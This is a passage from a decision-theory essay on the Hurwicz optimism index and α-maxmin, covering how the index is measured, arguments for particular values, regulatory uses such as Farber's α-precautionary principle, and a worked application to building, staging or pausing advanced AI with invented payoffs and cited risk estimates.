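Experiments can test this for moderately larger prizes, but they can't use real incentives for catastrophes. It is also uncertain how steady the index is when the stakes stay the same. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) offers 4,486 decisions by 246 adults, in the laboratory and online, partly for research on whether behaviour is stable. However, it contains raw choices rather than estimated indices.

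A rough measurement is sometimes enough. In the dam example, a possible loss of 1,000 against a gain of 100 gave a switching value of 0.91, far above almost every index in the 50-round experiment. A town with an index between 0.35 and 0.55 would reject the dam, and so would a town that became more pessimistic as the stakes rose. With a possible loss of 100, the switching value was 0.5, and none of these methods can measure one person's index well enough to settle the decision.

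### From a measured index to a justified one

Measuring the index can at least show that a planner's judgments are inconsistent. A planner who answers Luce and Raiffa's question with 3/8 and then approves a project with a switching value of 0.6 is not applying the rule consistently. The planner might have misjudged the simple case or the utilities, or might not accept the rule. The measurement does not show which, but the planner has a specific inconsistency to reconsider.

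A measured index can also be evidence of what a person would agree to. If a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, the patient's earlier answers about similar medical gambles are a better guide than the doctor's own optimism. Answers about a $15 prize are a much poorer guide, because the patient never agreed to have them used this way and might have answered differently if they had known. One person's willingness to take a gamble also doesn't show that others who would bear the losses consent to it.

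Measured attitudes are somewhat related to decisions outside the laboratory. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, by Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, found that people who were less sensitive to likelihood were less likely to own stocks or a private business, and that ambiguity aversion was only weakly related to owning stocks. In the model used here, δ represents insensitivity, so these findings support the measurement of δ more than that of α.

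None of this shows that an index is correct. An average of 0.44 describes a population that includes both people who avoid unknown odds and people who seek them, and survey data cannot establish which group is right. Dimmock and colleagues found more ambiguity aversion among college-educated respondents, and took this as evidence that the attitude does not simply result from poor cognitive skills. That inference is reasonable, but an attitude can still be mistaken when educated people hold it.

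Luce and Raiffa's method uses judgements about simple cases to help justify an index, but they must be considered judgements, and a quick choice between two boxes may not qualify. An experimenter could show people what their answers imply for losses, rare events and larger stakes, and let them revise those answers. An index that someone still accepted after this would more plausibly represent their settled attitude, but one person could end up with an index of 0.2 and another with 0.8.

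## What could justify one index over another?

If two people can reflect and settle on indices of 0.2 and 0.8, only an argument could show that either is mistaken. That argument must support a particular value, or at least a narrow range, that remains plausible when the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

### The case for zero

People who dislike uncertainty have a reason to choose a low index. Under complete ignorance, convexity requires an index of 0. But the ordinary dislike of unknown odds, as in Ellsberg's urn, requires only an index below ½.

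The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, argues that this dislike may be more reasonable in practice than in the laboratory. If two models of a situation have completely different implications, we probably don't understand the situation, and the truth may be unlike either model. It is as if the urn might also contain green balls, or the organisers might not pay the winners. This is a good reason for caution, but it concerns the list of outcomes more than the index. If something worse than the listed worst case could happen, the chooser should add it to the list and then apply whatever index they hold.

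Another argument is based on the duties of people who act for others. We expect a trustee to be more careful with a client's savings than with their own, but not to ignore every possible gain. Suppose one investment yields 100 for certain and another yields either 99 or 200, measured in the client's utility, with no information about which. A trustee with an index of 0 takes the certain 100. A client whose index is above the switching value of 1/101, about 0.01, would have preferred the other investment and could fairly complain.

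The philosopher John Rawls argued for maximin in ethics. He held that fair rules are the ones rational people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their position in society, and that these people would make the worst position as good as possible. According to *The ignorant observer* (Gajdos and Kandil, 2007), Rawls saw Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem as a step in that direction, and Maskin later made the argument precise.

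The theorem keeps both the best and the worst outcomes. In Maskin's version, which uses only the order of the outcomes, a single pessimistic choice is enough to make the rule ignore the best outcome. Without information about sizes, the rule cannot let a large gain in the best outcome make up for a small loss in the worst, so any pessimism becomes total. But such a rule treats a catastrophe and a mild disappointment alike if each ranks last, which makes it an odd basis for decisions in which the size of the worst outcome is the main concern.

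Rawls rested only part of his case on the theory of choice under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called maximin as a standard of fair distribution and as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things". The two can conflict. In the earthquake problem from Blanchet and colleagues, a pessimist who wants to avoid total collapse fully protects two of the three buildings. Someone who cares most about the worst-off residents protects all three equally, because otherwise one group is certain to lose its building. Blanchet and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind, spreading protection more equally always makes the total loss more ambiguous.

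Does impartiality at least favour pessimism? Gajdos and Kandil tested this with an observer who ranks policies without knowing which member of society they will be. The economist John Harsanyi had assumed that such an observer gives every identity an equal chance, which leads to ranking policies by average utility. Gajdos and Kandil instead let the observer regard every probability distribution over identities as possible. Under their strictest conditions, the value of a policy is

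V = θ × (utility of the worst-off person) + (1 − θ) × (average utility)

where θ lies between 0 and 1 and everyone's utility runs over the same range. Harsanyi's view is θ = 0 and Rawls's is θ = 1.

Suppose one policy gives nine people a utility of 1 and a tenth person 0, while another gives all ten people 0.6. The first policy scores 0.9(1 − θ) and the second scores 0.6, so the observer prefers the second if θ is above 1/3. Impartiality does not determine whether θ is above 1/3. Gajdos and Kandil conclude that impartiality cannot decide between Rawls and Harsanyi, and defend a mixture of the two.

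The weight θ differs from a Hurwicz index because the remaining weight goes to the average person instead of the best-off one. This is an improvement when the "states" are people, because under the Hurwicz rule the first policy would score α even if only one person got 1 and the other nine got 0.

In their 2006 draft of *The Ignorant Observer*, Gajdos and Kandil quote Rawls's requirement that probability judgements have an objective basis if they are to be grounds for rational decisions. This may be a reason to avoid probabilities behind the veil, but a chooser can avoid them with any index.

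The main problem with an index of 0 is that no benefit, however large, can make up for the slightest worsening of the worst case. Farber calls maximin a blunt tool when precaution uses up many resources or opportunities. He reports that Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and leading critic of the precautionary principle, has endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, but with guardrails to keep its use sensible. Those guardrails would have to let large benefits count to some extent, as a positive index does.

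A defender of maximin, which is an index of 0, might reserve it for cases in which gains above a guaranteed minimum matter little. But the utilities should already reflect how little those gains matter, and almost every index leads to the cautious choice when the possible loss is far larger than the possible gain. An index of 0 makes a difference only when the gain is large compared with the loss, which is where it is hardest to defend.

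### The case for one half

An index of ½ follows from a requirement of symmetry. If every payoff changes sign, so that gains become losses of the same size, the ranking of the acts should reverse. A chooser with index α is indifferent between an uncertain act that yields 0 or 1 and an act that yields α for certain. This indifference should survive the change of sign, which makes the acts worth −(1 − α) and −α. These values are equal only if α is ½.

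After the change of sign, the uncertain act yields 0 or −1 and scores −(1 − α), while the certain act scores −α. Reversing a tie gives a tie, so the two scores must be equal, which requires α = ½. This index satisfies the requirement for all acts, because it scores each act by the midpoint between its best and worst outcomes, and changing the sign of every payoff changes the sign of the midpoint.

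The requirement has some appeal in trade. Someone with an index of 0.3 would pay at most 0.3 for an uncertain gain of 0 or 1, but would charge at least 0.7 to owe someone the same uncertain amount. With an index of ½, which Binmore's framework also led to, both prices are 0.5. But quoting two prices isn't obviously irrational. A dealer who knows nothing about a painting might sensibly offer little for it and ask a lot to supply one like it.

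It is also unclear why gains and irreversible losses should be treated symmetrically. A town that turns down a good dam can usually build one later, but nobody can undo the town's destruction.

A defender of ½ can reply that the utilities should include this difference. If the town loses only 10 in benefits by waiting, but 1,000 in a burst because a burst ends any future the town might have had, α* is 0.99, so an index of ½ favours waiting. This is a good reply, because irreversibility makes the worst outcome worse, and a chooser who also lowered the index for it would count it twice.

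The requirement's more basic weakness is that it assumes what a cautious person denies. Suppose an act could gain 1,001 units of utility or lose 1,000, while refusing yields 0. If the utilities come from choices between lotteries with known odds, the chooser would accept this gamble on the toss of a fair coin. An index of ½ requires them to be just as willing when nobody knows the odds.

Someone who thinks ignorance is itself a reason for caution will refuse, especially if the loss is the end of their society, and the symmetry requirement gives them no reason to change their mind. Gajdos and Kandil similarly object that Harsanyi's equal chances express a psychological attitude, neutrality towards uncertainty, and not a demand of rationality. They make the same complaint about Rawls, who assumed extreme aversion to uncertainty.

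### Reading the weight as a probability

If the weight on the worst outcome were a probability, evidence could justify it as it does other probabilities. Strat (1989) offered such an interpretation in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*. Belief functions can assign a probability to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. Strat argued that when information is incomplete, no theory can recommend an act without a further assumption. He assumed a probability that the ambiguity would resolve in the chooser's favour.

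Suppose a box holds ten tickets. Nine of them have known prizes that average 6, and the tenth is sealed and pays somewhere between 1 and 20. With an index of ½, the sealed ticket counts as 10.5, so a random draw is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 6.45. Someone who thinks the sealed ticket pays either 1 or 20, with equal probability, gets the same answer. Strat proved that his method always gives the same expected values as a probabilistic analysis that makes the same assumption.

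But this equivalence is also a reason to state the probability openly. If the chooser says that the ticket pays 20 with probability ½, others can ask why, point out that organisers rarely hide large prizes, and persuade the chooser to lower the probability. They cannot do this if the chooser calls the number optimism. The chooser can also revise an explicit probability as evidence arrives.

The weight also goes to whichever state gives an act its best outcome, so if it were a probability, a state's probability would have to depend on which bet the person makes. Srivastava (1997), in *Decision making under ambiguity*, used Strat's approach to explain why people avoid unknown odds in Ellsberg's urn. This may describe how people behave, but the colours of the balls do not depend on the bet. Treating the weight as a probability makes more sense against an opponent who moves after seeing the chooser's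 act. The weight could then reflect evidence about the opponent, but it would apply only to dealings with that opponent.

The problem is more obvious when the stakes are high. Under this interpretation, a town with an index of 0.4 that knows nothing about its dam assigns a probability of 0.6 to the dam bursting. An engineer who announced that figure without evidence would have to withdraw it, and the town's figure is equally unsupported even if it is called an attitude.

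### More ambiguity, less optimism

Perhaps the index should depend on how much the chooser knows. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* describes Jean-Yves Jaffray's general version of the rule, in which the index can differ from one group of unresolved outcomes to another. This allows more caution where the worst case is more serious, but the chooser must then justify several indices instead of one.

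Ma and colleagues proposed a formula that calculates the index from the evidence. For each group of outcomes that the evidence leaves open, they take the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes in the group and multiply it by the group's probability. They add up the results and divide by the logarithm of the total number of possible outcomes. This gives a measure of ambiguity, N, which runs from 0 when the evidence gives each single outcome a probability to 1 under complete ignorance. They use N as the weight on the worst outcome, so the optimism index is

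α = 1 − N

For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. With probability 0.5 the evidence settles which one will occur, and with probability 0.5 it narrows them down to two. Then N is (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1)/2 = 0.25, and α is 0.75.

The formula yields a number and avoids Ellsberg's paradox, but *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* calls it weakly justified. One problem is that it depends on how many outcomes are listed. If we add four outcomes that the evidence rules out, the divisor rises from 2 to 3, N falls to about 0.17, and the chooser becomes more optimistic for no good reason. The formula also takes no account of how bad the outcomes are.

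This second defect matters most when a catastrophe is possible. Suppose a venture could yield either 100 or −100,000. With probability 0.99 the evidence establishes that it will yield 100, and with probability 0.01 it leaves both outcomes open. N is then 0.01 and α is 0.99. The venture scores about 90, so the chooser should prefer it to a guaranteed 50. With an index of ½ it would score about −400. The formula makes the chooser nearly ignore the ambiguity because there is so little of it, although all the danger lies there. Under complete ignorance, the formula gives an index of 0 and has the same problems as maximin.

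The idea behind the formula may also count ambiguity twice. If the index is below ½, α-maxmin already gives an uncertain act a lower value when the range of probabilities widens equally on both sides.

### Permissible attitudes

If no argument picks out a single value, perhaps rational people can choose different values. Pettigrew develops a view like this for beliefs. In *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, he says he wants to use something like Hurwicz's rule to understand how people select their initial degrees of belief, or credences. Strong credences carry what he calls epistemic risk, because they are very accurate if right and very inaccurate if wrong.

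A simple case shows how the index could settle a credence. Suppose someone must choose a credence p in rain and measures inaccuracy by (1 − p)² if it rains and by p² if it does not. If p is at least ½, rain is the better case, and the Hurwicz score is

−α(1 − p)² − (1 − α)p²

This score is highest at p = α when α is ½ or more, and at p = ½ when α is lower. By symmetry, a credence of 1 − p always scores the same as p. Someone with an index of 0.8 should therefore start with a credence of either 0.8 or 0.2, while anyone with an index of ½ or below should start at ½. On a permissive view, all of these people can be rational.

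It is plausible that more than one set of initial credences can be rational, since people can each keep their own. But a town has to make a single decision about whether to build a dam. If one council member has an index of 0.2 and another has 0.8, telling them that both attitudes are rational does not help them decide, and it may prolong the dispute because neither has to admit a mistake.

Permission to risk one's own accuracy or money also does not extend to risking other people's lives. A mountaineer may rationally accept a dangerous route but would need a further argument to take someone else's child along it. If the permissible range included an index of 0.99, an official could permissibly risk losing a town for a benefit about a hundredth the size of the loss.

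### An index set by government

Governments have to make such choices even if philosophers cannot agree on an index. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, says that his concluding paragraphs might amount to a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists. Farber had already made a concrete proposal in an article of 2011, which appeared in shortened form as *Uncertainty* (2012). His "α-precautionary principle" applies α-maxmin to regulation. It asks officials three questions:

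1. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider?
2. What is the worst outcome worth considering?
3. How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing the two?

Farber uses α as the weight on the worst case, so the figures below convert his values. He suggests that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews US regulations, could set benchmark values for the index, set rules for testing other values, and review agencies that depart from the benchmark. Evidence about how people handle ambiguity might narrow the range of values, as might norms that officials develop through experience.

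Unlike the ordinary precautionary principle, this principle also guards against losing the benefits of the best case. Gordon Woo, in *Comment on "Uncertainty"*, sees practical merit in making these forgone benefits explicit and measurable so that others can audit the decision.

Farber's main case is climate change. He calculates the cost of doing nothing by weighting the harm in the worst and best cases:

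| Optimism index | Worst case | Best case | Cost of doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Harm of $1 trillion | No harm | $0.5 trillion |
| 0.99 | Harm of $1,000 trillion | Benefit of $1 trillion | About $9 trillion |
| 0.99 | Harm of $10,000 trillion | Benefit of $1 trillion | About $99 trillion |

The last row corrects Farber's conversion of $10¹⁶ to $1,000 trillion; it is $10,000 trillion. He uses this figure, from the economist William Nordhaus, as the loss from the end of civilisation. The correction strengthens his point that even an extreme optimist should invest heavily in preventing climate change. On his own figures, doing nothing has a positive cost at any index below about 0.999.

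However, the calculation scores only doing nothing. It supports spending up to that amount if the spending would remove the danger. Farber says that even the most stringent politically feasible policy would probably still carry a risk of catastrophe. If both options could end in the same collapse, the original Hurwicz rule ranks them only by their best outcomes and may favour doing nothing. To support his conclusion, Farber would need evidence that the policy lowers the highest credible probability of collapse, a reduction that α-maxmin could take into account.

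Farber's other case is nanotechnology. Because its possible benefits are very large, he thinks the principle would probably not justify blocking research and development, but would justify studying health and safety and restricting uses that might expose the public until more is known. The advice is sensible, but Farber gives no index or utilities for it, so it is hard to say how much the formula contributed.

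He does give one reason for weighting the worst case heavily. The probabilities of extreme outcomes may fall so slowly that nobody can estimate them, a pattern known as a fat tail. A regulator can then stop at some plausible worst case and give it extra weight to make up for the worse ones left out.

The right weight then depends on which worst case the regulator chooses. As with the dam, a high index and a severe worst case can lead to the same choice as a low index and a milder one. A benchmark index from OMB would therefore mean little without a rule for choosing the worst case. Farber also quotes the *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which based its weight on judgements about likelihood, the severity of losses and the policymaker's cautiousness. A weight that combines these is hard to defend, because severity already affects the utilities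 and views about likelihood belong in the set of priors.

A common index would still be useful. To avoid a possible loss of 100, an agency with an index of 0.3 would give up a possible benefit of 233, while one with an index of 0.7 would give up only 43. A common index would prevent such differences and make it harder for an agency to choose an index that fits the conclusion it wants. But any common value would do this, just as either side of the road works if everyone drives on it. Unlike the choice of side, the choice of index also determines who bears a risk of catastrophe.

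### Whose index should count?

Farber would leave the choice of index to elected or appointed officials, and in 2022 he added that outside experts, legislators and journalists could scrutinise it. Such scrutiny is a good reason for officials to state an index publicly, but it doesn't justify using their own. Officials may be too cautious if voters blame them for disasters but not for missed benefits, or too bold if a dam is unlikely to burst before they leave office.

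The median citizen's index would be more representative. If everyone agrees about the utilities, each person's vote between two acts depends only on whether their index is above or below α*, so the person with the median index always votes with the majority. But the benefits and risks of a dam usually fall on different people. Suppose 900 residents on high ground would get cheaper power and 100 in the valley would die if the dam burst. The median resident is likely to live on high ground, and that resident's optimism is a poor guide to what people in the valley should have to accept.

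One could ask the people in the valley instead. If each of them had a veto, the most pessimistic person would decide, and a single follower of maximin could block every dam. Refusing to build may also endanger others, such as hospital patients who depend on reliable power, who could demand a veto too. Some of those at risk cannot answer at all. Farber quotes OMB guidance that future citizens cannot take part in choices that will affect them.

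Could a planner combine everyone's indices instead of choosing one? If people agree about the utilities, averaging works. Two people with indices of 0.2 and 0.6 have an average index of 0.4, and a planner who uses it never overrules a preference that both of them share. The method fails when people do well in different states. Suppose Ann and Bob both have an index of 0.4:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Value to each |
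| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 10 | 4 |
| Safe alternative | Ann 4.5, Bob 4.5 | Ann 4.5, Bob 4.5 | 4.5 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the safe alternative. But the project yields a total of 10 in either state and the alternative yields 9, so a planner who applies the rule to the total chooses the project at every index. The planner can object that Ann and Bob each give extra weight to a different state and can't both be right about which state deserves it. Ann and Bob can answer that the planner has overruled everyone affected.

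With an index of ½, Ann and Bob would each value the project at 5, half of the planner's total of 10, and the conflict would disappear. But it returns with three people and three states. If each person gets 10 in a different state and 0 in the others, each values the project at 5 and prefers it to a guaranteed 4. The planner prefers the guaranteed option because it yields a total of 12 instead of 10.

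Gajdos and Kandil's theorem does not solve this problem, although it concerns a whole society. They assume that individuals follow expected utility theory, so the observer has no individual attitudes to ambiguity to combine. The weight θ expresses the observer's own attitude to not knowing who they will be. The theorem makes θ unique for a given observer, but two impartial observers can have different values of θ and rank the same policies differently.

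## What does the rule say about building or pausing advanced AI?

Searches turned up no published application of the Hurwicz rule or α-maxmin to the choice between building and pausing advanced AI. Sunstein comes close, suggesting that AI may raise problems of Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, but the rule he considers for such cases is maximin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes techniques for deep uncertainty, such as testing each option against many plausible futures, and concludes that their suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. The analysis below therefore uses mostly invented utilities, which can show which disagreements change the rule's answer but not what anyone should do.

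A pause here means halting the development of AI systems more capable than today's for several years, while people keep using existing systems and researchers keep working on safety. Pacing means slowing development without stopping it. Both were under discussion in late 2026. In September, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, then called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) recounts that President Trump refused and that the Chinese response was hostile. On 30 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*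 (2026), Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A day later, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

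### Four versions of the choice

Suppose that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, yields 100 if it arrives soon, is safe and cures most diseases, and 0 if it ends in human extinction. Pausing yields 70 if most of the benefits still come, but late, and 20 if the pause drags on and the world stagnates. The worst outcome of pausing is 20 better than that of building, and its best outcome is 30 worse, so α* is 20/(20 + 30), or 0.4.

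The table shows what happens when one of these invented numbers changes.

| Change | Build | Pause | Choice under the Hurwicz rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 or 0 | 70 or 20 | Build if α is above 0.4 |
| A pause can also end in extinction | 100 or 0 | 70 or 0 | Build at every α above 0 |
| Extinction is much worse | 100 or −1,000 | 70 or 20 | Build only if α is above about 0.97 |
| Waiting leads to a better future | 100 or 0 | 110 or 20 | Pause at every α |

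Someone with an index of 0.3 would pause in the first version and build in the second. Someone with an index of 0.6 would build in the first and pause in the third. The two would agree in the fourth.

The second version depends mainly on the factual question of whether a pause would rule out extinction. It would not if a rival kept building. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses estimates from the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped. If one country paused for longer than that, the rival could cause the same catastrophe.

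Whether rivals would keep building depends partly on what they stand to gain. In the game model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a mutual pause becomes stable more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither side can be sure that the race can be won. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that a state needs no altruism to stop, because the expected value of racing turns negative once losing control of the AI is harmful enough. Both models give some support to keeping the worst outcome of a pause at 20, but only if the main competitors join the pause.

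A pause could end badly even without a rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a world without superintelligence still faces other threats to its survival, including new weapons that advanced AI might help to counter. If a pause leaves any chance of extinction, however small, its worst outcome is 0 and the rule favours building. Shared catastrophes cancel here too, which makes the second version a poor guide, because almost everyone who wants a pause expects it to make extinction less likely and very few would claim that it makes extinction impossible.

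The third version is mostly a moral dispute about whether to count the people who would never live if humanity went extinct, since nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. If those people count, humanity's future may be so long that a pause of a few decades would lose only a tiny share of it, while extinction would lose all of it. The gap between the worst outcomes is then far larger than the gap between the best ones, and α* approaches 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using probabilities. In one of its scenarios, the long-run risk of extinction is almost negligible, yet a planner acting for society would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, particularly if the planner discounts the future only slightly.

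It's harder to say what would make the fourth version true. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants humanity to prevent superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead. If those could deliver most of the benefits, the best outcome of a pause would rise well above 70. It would exceed 100 only if waiting improved the future by more than the loss from delay, for instance because societies used the time to decide how to share the benefits. Whether they would is a factual question. There is a moral question here too, because the benefits of waiting would go partly to people not yet born, while the loss would fall on people who died before the technology arrived.

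### Counting only people alive today

In one calculation, Bostrom values the outcomes by counting only the remaining years of people now alive. He assumes that they have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. They would have about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and none if it kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

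Launching now yields 1,400 or 0, and never launching yields 40 for certain, so the Hurwicz rule switches between them at α* = 40/1,400, or about 0.03. This equals 1 minus Bostrom's 97%. When one act is certain and the other has two outcomes, the switching value equals the chance of success at which the two acts have the same expected value. But evidence about AI can only help estimate the chance of success. It doesn't help choose the index.

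The result depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. Bostrom also considers a case in which it adds only 20 years, for a total of 60. The acceptable risk then falls to one third and α* rises to two thirds. Two people who care only about those now alive and share an index of 0.5 could therefore disagree about building because only one of them expects a cure for ageing.

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch, since safety research may reduce the risk during a delay. In his model, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, and it is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. Fast progress soon makes the risk small, so a long wait is unnecessary. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little while people continue to die of other causes.

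The Hurwicz rule can't reproduce any of this, because it ignores the fall in the probability of catastrophe that makes waiting worthwhile in Bostrom's model. On Bostrom's figures, and with a constant death rate, about 22% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. People now alive would live an average of about 9 more years if the launch then failed and about 1,099 if it succeeded. Launching now instead would give them about 9 fewer years in the worst case and 301 more in the best, so α* is again about 0.03. A delay of one year or fifty gives the same figure, because both differences change in proportion. Under the rule, anyone with an index above 0.03 should launch at once, and anyone with a lower index should never launch.

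### Building in stages

Few people in the debate want either to build as fast as possible or to stop for good. Suppose there is a staged option in which developers build one step at a time, outside evaluators test each system, and everyone stops if the tests go badly. In the first version of the invented payoffs, let this option yield 80 at best and 15 at worst.

| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome | Score at α = 0.3 | Score at α = 0.4 | Score at α = 0.5 |
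| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build | 100 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Build in stages | 80 | 15 | 34.5 | 41 | 47.5 |
| Pause | 70 | 20 | 35 | 40 | 45 |

The staged option beats pausing if α is above 1/3 and beats building if α is below 3/7, or about 0.43, so it wins only between those two values, and by at most one point. With a worst outcome of 15, it never wins unless its best outcome is above 77.5. If its best outcome were 76 instead of 80, it would score 39.4 at α = 0.4, where building and pausing tie at 40, and it would lose by more at every other α.

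So the rule won't choose a staged plan just because it is a compromise. Compared with pausing, the plan must gain more upside than building does for each unit of safety given up. Its advocates generally believe it does much better than that. A plan that yielded 90 at best and 18 at worst would be chosen at any index from about 0.09 to 0.64, a range that includes most people whose index has been measured.

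The 15 is open to question because it assumes that the stages slow things down enough to matter and that people stop when they should. Lifland's group estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues, as Anthropic did, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. It expects a longer delay from a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it for AI research. With a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about 3.5 to 5 months later. Lifland says these model results have wide uncertainty. If the stages leave the worst outcome at 0, the staged option scores lower than building at every index above 0.

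For many of his settings, Bostrom instead favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. The argument for a late pause is that researchers learn more from systems close to the dangerous ones. Amodei makes a related point about the calls for a pause in 2023. He thinks the models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The objection to a late pause is that it leaves little room for error in judging where the danger begins.

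### A range of risks

Under α-maxmin, a pause can score higher than building now because it makes catastrophe less likely, just as reinforcing the dam does. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of catastrophe between 0.01 and 0.5 if developers build now, and between 0.005 and 0.2 if they pause first. Catastrophe is worth 0 either way, while success is worth 100 now and 80 after a pause.

| Act | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
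| --- | --- | --- |
| Build | 50 | 99 |
| Pause | 64 | 79.6 |

Pausing is 14 better than building at the low end and 19.4 worse at the high end, so α* is 14/33.4, or about 0.42. Under the original rule, building would win at every index above 0. If we apply the same ranges to Bostrom's figures for years of life, and replace the pause with his ten-year delay, α* rises from 0.03 to about 0.38, so delay wins at more values of the index.

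Now lower the highest credible risk of building from 0.5 to 0.2 and leave everything else alone. Building is then worth between 80 and 99 and wins at every index. Even a pause that removed all risk would be worth only 80, which building matches at its worst. The highest figure that a chooser takes seriously therefore does a great deal of the work:

| Highest credible risk if building | Lowest expected utility of building | Choice |
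| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 80 | Build at every α |
| 0.5 | 50 | Build if α is above 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 25 | Build if α is above 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 1 | Build if α is above 0.76 |

The value lost by pausing matters as much. If success after a pause were worth 95 instead of 80, and the pause reduced the highest credible risk from 0.2 to 0.05, building would be worth 80 to 99 and pausing about 90 to 94.5. α* would then be about 0.70, even though the estimated risk of building had not changed.

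Both risks may depend on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe, which is unknown. They would both be at the low end of their ranges if it is easy and at the high end if it is hard. Someone with an index of 0.42 would then choose as if they gave the easy case a probability of 0.42, as with the two climate models.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

Some people who study AI take risks as high as 0.5 seriously. The economist Charles Jones reported in 2025 that the mean estimates of existential risk in a survey of experts were above 10%, with the exact figure depending on the question. Gan cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which humanity has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI if development runs at full speed through the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

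These figures don't measure the same thing. The 75% assumes a particular speed of development, while the survey averages don't show how much lower the experts think the risk would be after a pause, which the comparison requires. The averages also don't show the lowest and highest estimates, which α-maxmin depends on. If a regulator knew that the risk of building was exactly 10%, building would be worth 90 on the scale above and would beat any pause. But a mean of 10% could come from experts whose estimates range from 1% to 50%.

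A set of priors that includes both Jones's survey and the AI Futures Project would reach at least 0.75, which puts α* at 0.67 or more. Leaving out the AI Futures Project could bring the upper end below 0.36, and building would then win at every index above 0. The project's 75% figure is a considered judgement, not a measurement, so there is a case for including it and a case for leaving it out. The dispute about whom to include may matter more than the one about the index.

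Gan's own model is the most detailed source on the risk after slowing down. In this model, a lab divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. Danger comes both from having a powerful model in use and from advancing to a stronger one. During a pause, the danger from advancing stops but the danger from use continues. Also in the model, a pause makes later models safer than they would otherwise have been only if the freed computing power goes to safety research rather than to customers.

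Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe to about 1% and to delay development by no more than a year. Without protection, the final AI model in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. By the central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, so the research takes about 17 months in total. Development can take at most 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the central estimate.

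This is a worst-case approach because the promise must hold for every level of productivity that the regulator can't rule out. That is equivalent to setting the index to 0 for that one unknown. If the lab first concentrates on safety and then resumes development, the model gives a risk of 8% at the lowest productivity for which the method works, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

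Gan does not convert risk and services into one unit, but an invented conversion shows how the index would affect the choice. Let success be worth 100 at full speed and 87 with the slower plan. If the risk is between 0.01 and 0.75 at full speed and between 0.005 and 0.08 with the slower plan, α* is about 0.82, so only a strong optimist would choose full speed. The 87 probably overstates what the slower plan would lose, because the benefits of AI would last much longer than five years. However, the 0.08 may be too low, since it comes from a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. A lab that faced a risk of exactly 1% a month for the full 30 months would face a total risk of about 26%.

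### Where the sides disagree

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for stopping in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom, they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom and want a global ban on developing it. If they put the risk of building between 0.95 and 0.99, building is worth at most 5 on the scale used above, and pausing wins at every index, even if the risk after a pause could be as high as 0.9. Critics who call them pessimists are right about their probabilities, but even a complete optimist in Hurwicz's sense would stop after accepting those probabilities.

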